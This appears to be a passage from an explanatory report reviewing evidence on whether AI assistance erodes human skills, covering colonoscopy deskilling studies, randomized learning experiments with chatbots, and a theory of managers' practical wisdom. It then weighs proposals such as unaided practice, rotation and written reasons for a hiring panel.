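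The results with AI are also hard to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas or cancers in 25.3% of patients, more than in unaided examinations during the same months but fewer than in unaided examinations before the AI arrived. Perhaps the doctors had become less skilled and the AI made up for only part of the loss. But a change in patients or working conditions that affected everyone would also explain the results. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, and the decline remained, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

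Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. After the clinics introduced the AI, they switched it on for some days and off for others. A doctor who had got used to waiting for marks on the screen might have searched less actively on the days without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when they had such a tool. Such a habit of attention might disappear if the clinics stopped using the AI altogether.

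Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how doctors perform after AI is taken away. Thirteen doctors in Norway did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
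|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. This is reassuring, but the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a loss nearly as large as the one in the Polish study is still possible.

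The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues of more than 4,700 colonoscopies at one clinic. As in Poland, doctors continued to use the AI for some examinations, but their detection rate without it did not fall. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. However, the research team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill from using the AI.

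The evidence that such tools cause deskilling therefore rests on one study, whose result has a plausible alternative explanation, and two other studies did not find the effect. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about their study, called it hypothesis-generating. The study also provides little direct evidence about hiring panels, because spotting a polyp on a screen in real time is very different from weighing an application that a chatbot has summarised.

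### Learning a skill with an assistant

There is better evidence that people can fail to acquire a skill, because researchers can randomly assign learners to work with or without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) brings together the main experiments.

| Learners | What the AI did | Result afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school students learning maths | Answered as an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot | Exam scores 17% lower than without AI |
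| | Gave hints instead of solutions | No detectable difference from learning without AI |
| 52 software developers learning a new code library | Whatever they asked | Quiz scores 17% lower |
| 120 people studying a subject | Whatever they asked | 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 211 people studying a subject | Whatever they asked | Test scores 0.27 standard deviations higher |
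| 968 people practising empathic communication | Assessed and guided their own attempts | 0.98 standard deviations better |

In the maths experiment, the ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on practice problems by 48%, but they later did worse in the exam. Anyone who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping them learn. A manager could likewise think a new panel member is learning because she writes excellent assessments with an assistant from her first week.

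The maths and communication experiments provide the strongest evidence about how to use AI, because the researchers decided what kind of help people got. Hints seem to have avoided most of the harm in the maths experiment, and feedback on people's own attempts helped them in the communication experiment. But making learners do more of the thinking does not always help. In another trial that Fan describes, students who received only questions to reflect on revised their work less often than students who were told what to fix.

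In the other experiments, people chose how to use the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the software developers who handed their work over to it scored lowest. Among the 211 people who did better with AI, the gains were mostly among those who asked it to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. This suggests that asking for explanations preserves learning, but more motivated people may also be more likely to ask for them.

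Even brief use of AI can affect how people work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and 191 of them had an AI that would give the solution if they typed "answer?". Once the AI was taken away, they did worse and gave up more readily than people who had never had it. According to Fan, the harm across the paper's experiments was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

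*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked an AI for help later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. However, those who asked may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) warns that experiments with brief AI assistance do not show a lasting loss of skill. Someone who learns less in an hour with a chatbot may catch up later. Most participants were students or beginners, and none were learning to make decisions in a team.

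Interviews suggest how the effect might arise at work. Most of the junior software developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and making mistakes. In 12 of the 13 interviews, the juniors said they no longer needed to ask senior colleagues how to write a piece of code, and asked them only about things like business rules and the design of the whole system. That saves the seniors time, but gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior hasn't understood. Some juniors had made rules for themselves, such as never using a function without knowing why it was there, but nobody has tested whether such rules work.

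### Do managers lose practical wisdom?

Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues make a similar argument in the *Academy of Management Review* about managers' "phronesis", the practical wisdom people develop through experience, reflection and dealing with others. An experienced manager may know, for example, that a candidate's hesitation about moving city matters more than a gap in her CV.

The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises the argument that managers under time pressure use AI as a shortcut, so they stop asking questions, looking for other views and learning from what happens. On this account, they eventually depend on answers that lack the context a complex decision needs. The researchers call this "epistemic de-skilling".

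They also describe the opposite, "epistemic up-skilling", which they consider most likely when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. An AI often can't adequately explain its recommendations, so a manager who has to defend one must work out the missing reasons, and may come to understand the problem better. Lindebaum stresses that this takes persistent effort.

This is a theoretical model without experimental data. The first half fits the learning experiments, in which people who handed over the work tended to learn least, but their participants were beginners, not managers who already had the skill. The second half depends on managers noticing that the AI's explanation is inadequate, but participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment usually accepted answers even when the explanations contradicted themselves.

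It probably also matters when managers learn that they will have to justify a decision. A manager who knows this before she decides has a reason to look for weaknesses in the case, whereas West Midlands Police had to justify a recommendation they had already made. An experiment could give all managers the same assistant, tell a randomly chosen group in advance that they will have to defend their decisions, and test everyone's judgement without the assistant several months later.

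### Which skills are worth keeping?

Losing a skill is not always harmful. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors with a reliable tool may practise one part of a task less and give more attention to other parts. A doctor who spends less effort scanning for polyps could spend more on examining hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if people lose the abilities they need when the tool is missing, faulty or misleading.

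This is a good argument against preserving every skill for its own sake. A panel loses little by forgetting how to format comparison tables if an assistant does it reliably. But the comparison with autopilot also shows the risk. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors cite research in which heavy use of automation weakened pilots' manual flying skills, which they still need when the automation fails.

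A team may need fewer skills to notice errors in a task than to do the whole task. Someone who has forgotten long multiplication can still see that 19 × 21 cannot be 4,000. But a panel member can hardly tell whether an assistant's assessment of a work sample is fair unless she could judge the sample herself. She also needs to be able to read an original application closely enough to see what a summary has left out.

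A team's needs during an outage depend on how long it can wait. A hiring panel can usually postpone its meeting until the assistant is working again, so it may need little more than access to the original applications. A doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy has to continue, and so needs to be able to find polyps without the AI.

A panel can answer for its decisions only if it understands its own criteria and the evidence well enough to explain them to a rejected applicant. It can let an assistant draft the letter, but someone has to be able to say whether it gives the real reasons. Lindebaum and colleagues expect managers to lose this skill if they use AI as a shortcut.

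Not every member needs all of these skills, but a team that relies on one experienced person to catch errors will have a problem when that person leaves. If its junior members have learned everything with an assistant, there may be nobody ready to take over.

### Practice, rotation and written reasons

An assistant that gives learners hints, or comments on their own attempts, can avoid much of the harm caused by one that supplies answers. Researchers have tested this directly, but proposals for protecting the skills people already have are mostly untested.

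The most common proposal is regular practice without the AI. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest scheduling it in routine work or simulations, and measuring performance with and without the AI separately. The Polish study gives reason to doubt that practice alone is enough. After the AI was introduced, doctors in the study still did almost half of their examinations without it, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the AI caused the decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

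One possible reason is that people learn little from practice if they never find out what they missed, and doctors do not usually find out about a polyp they overlooked. Practising on old cases with known answers would provide that feedback, but none of these studies compared practice with and without feedback.

Measuring unaided performance would at least show whether there is a problem. Sánchez proposes such audits as a safety measure but says they still need testing. They are easier in medicine, where some clinics already track how often each doctor finds adenomas. A panel could do something similar only for factual questions, such as whether a candidate meets the formal requirements.

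Rotation could mean taking turns screening without the assistant, or swapping tasks so that nobody goes years without doing one of them. It would keep more than one person in practice and give the team an unaided judgement to compare with the assistant's. None of the studies described here tested rotation. The closest example is the Polish clinics, which alternated between days with and without AI, but they did so to run a trial, not to maintain skills.

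Lindebaum's model supports having people write down their reasons, but nobody has tested whether this preserves judgement. Sánchez also favours written reasons in medicine, citing a recommendation that doctors record why they accepted or rejected an AI's advice, with a reason other than that it came from the AI. This would make disagreements visible to colleagues, whether or not it preserved anyone's skills.

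The weakness is that an assistant can write the reasons too. A panel member who accepts its recommendation can ask for three sentences of justification and paste them into the form without thinking harder about the candidate. She would find it harder to delegate the work if she had to explain the decision aloud to her colleagues and answer their questions without the assistant's draft in front of her.
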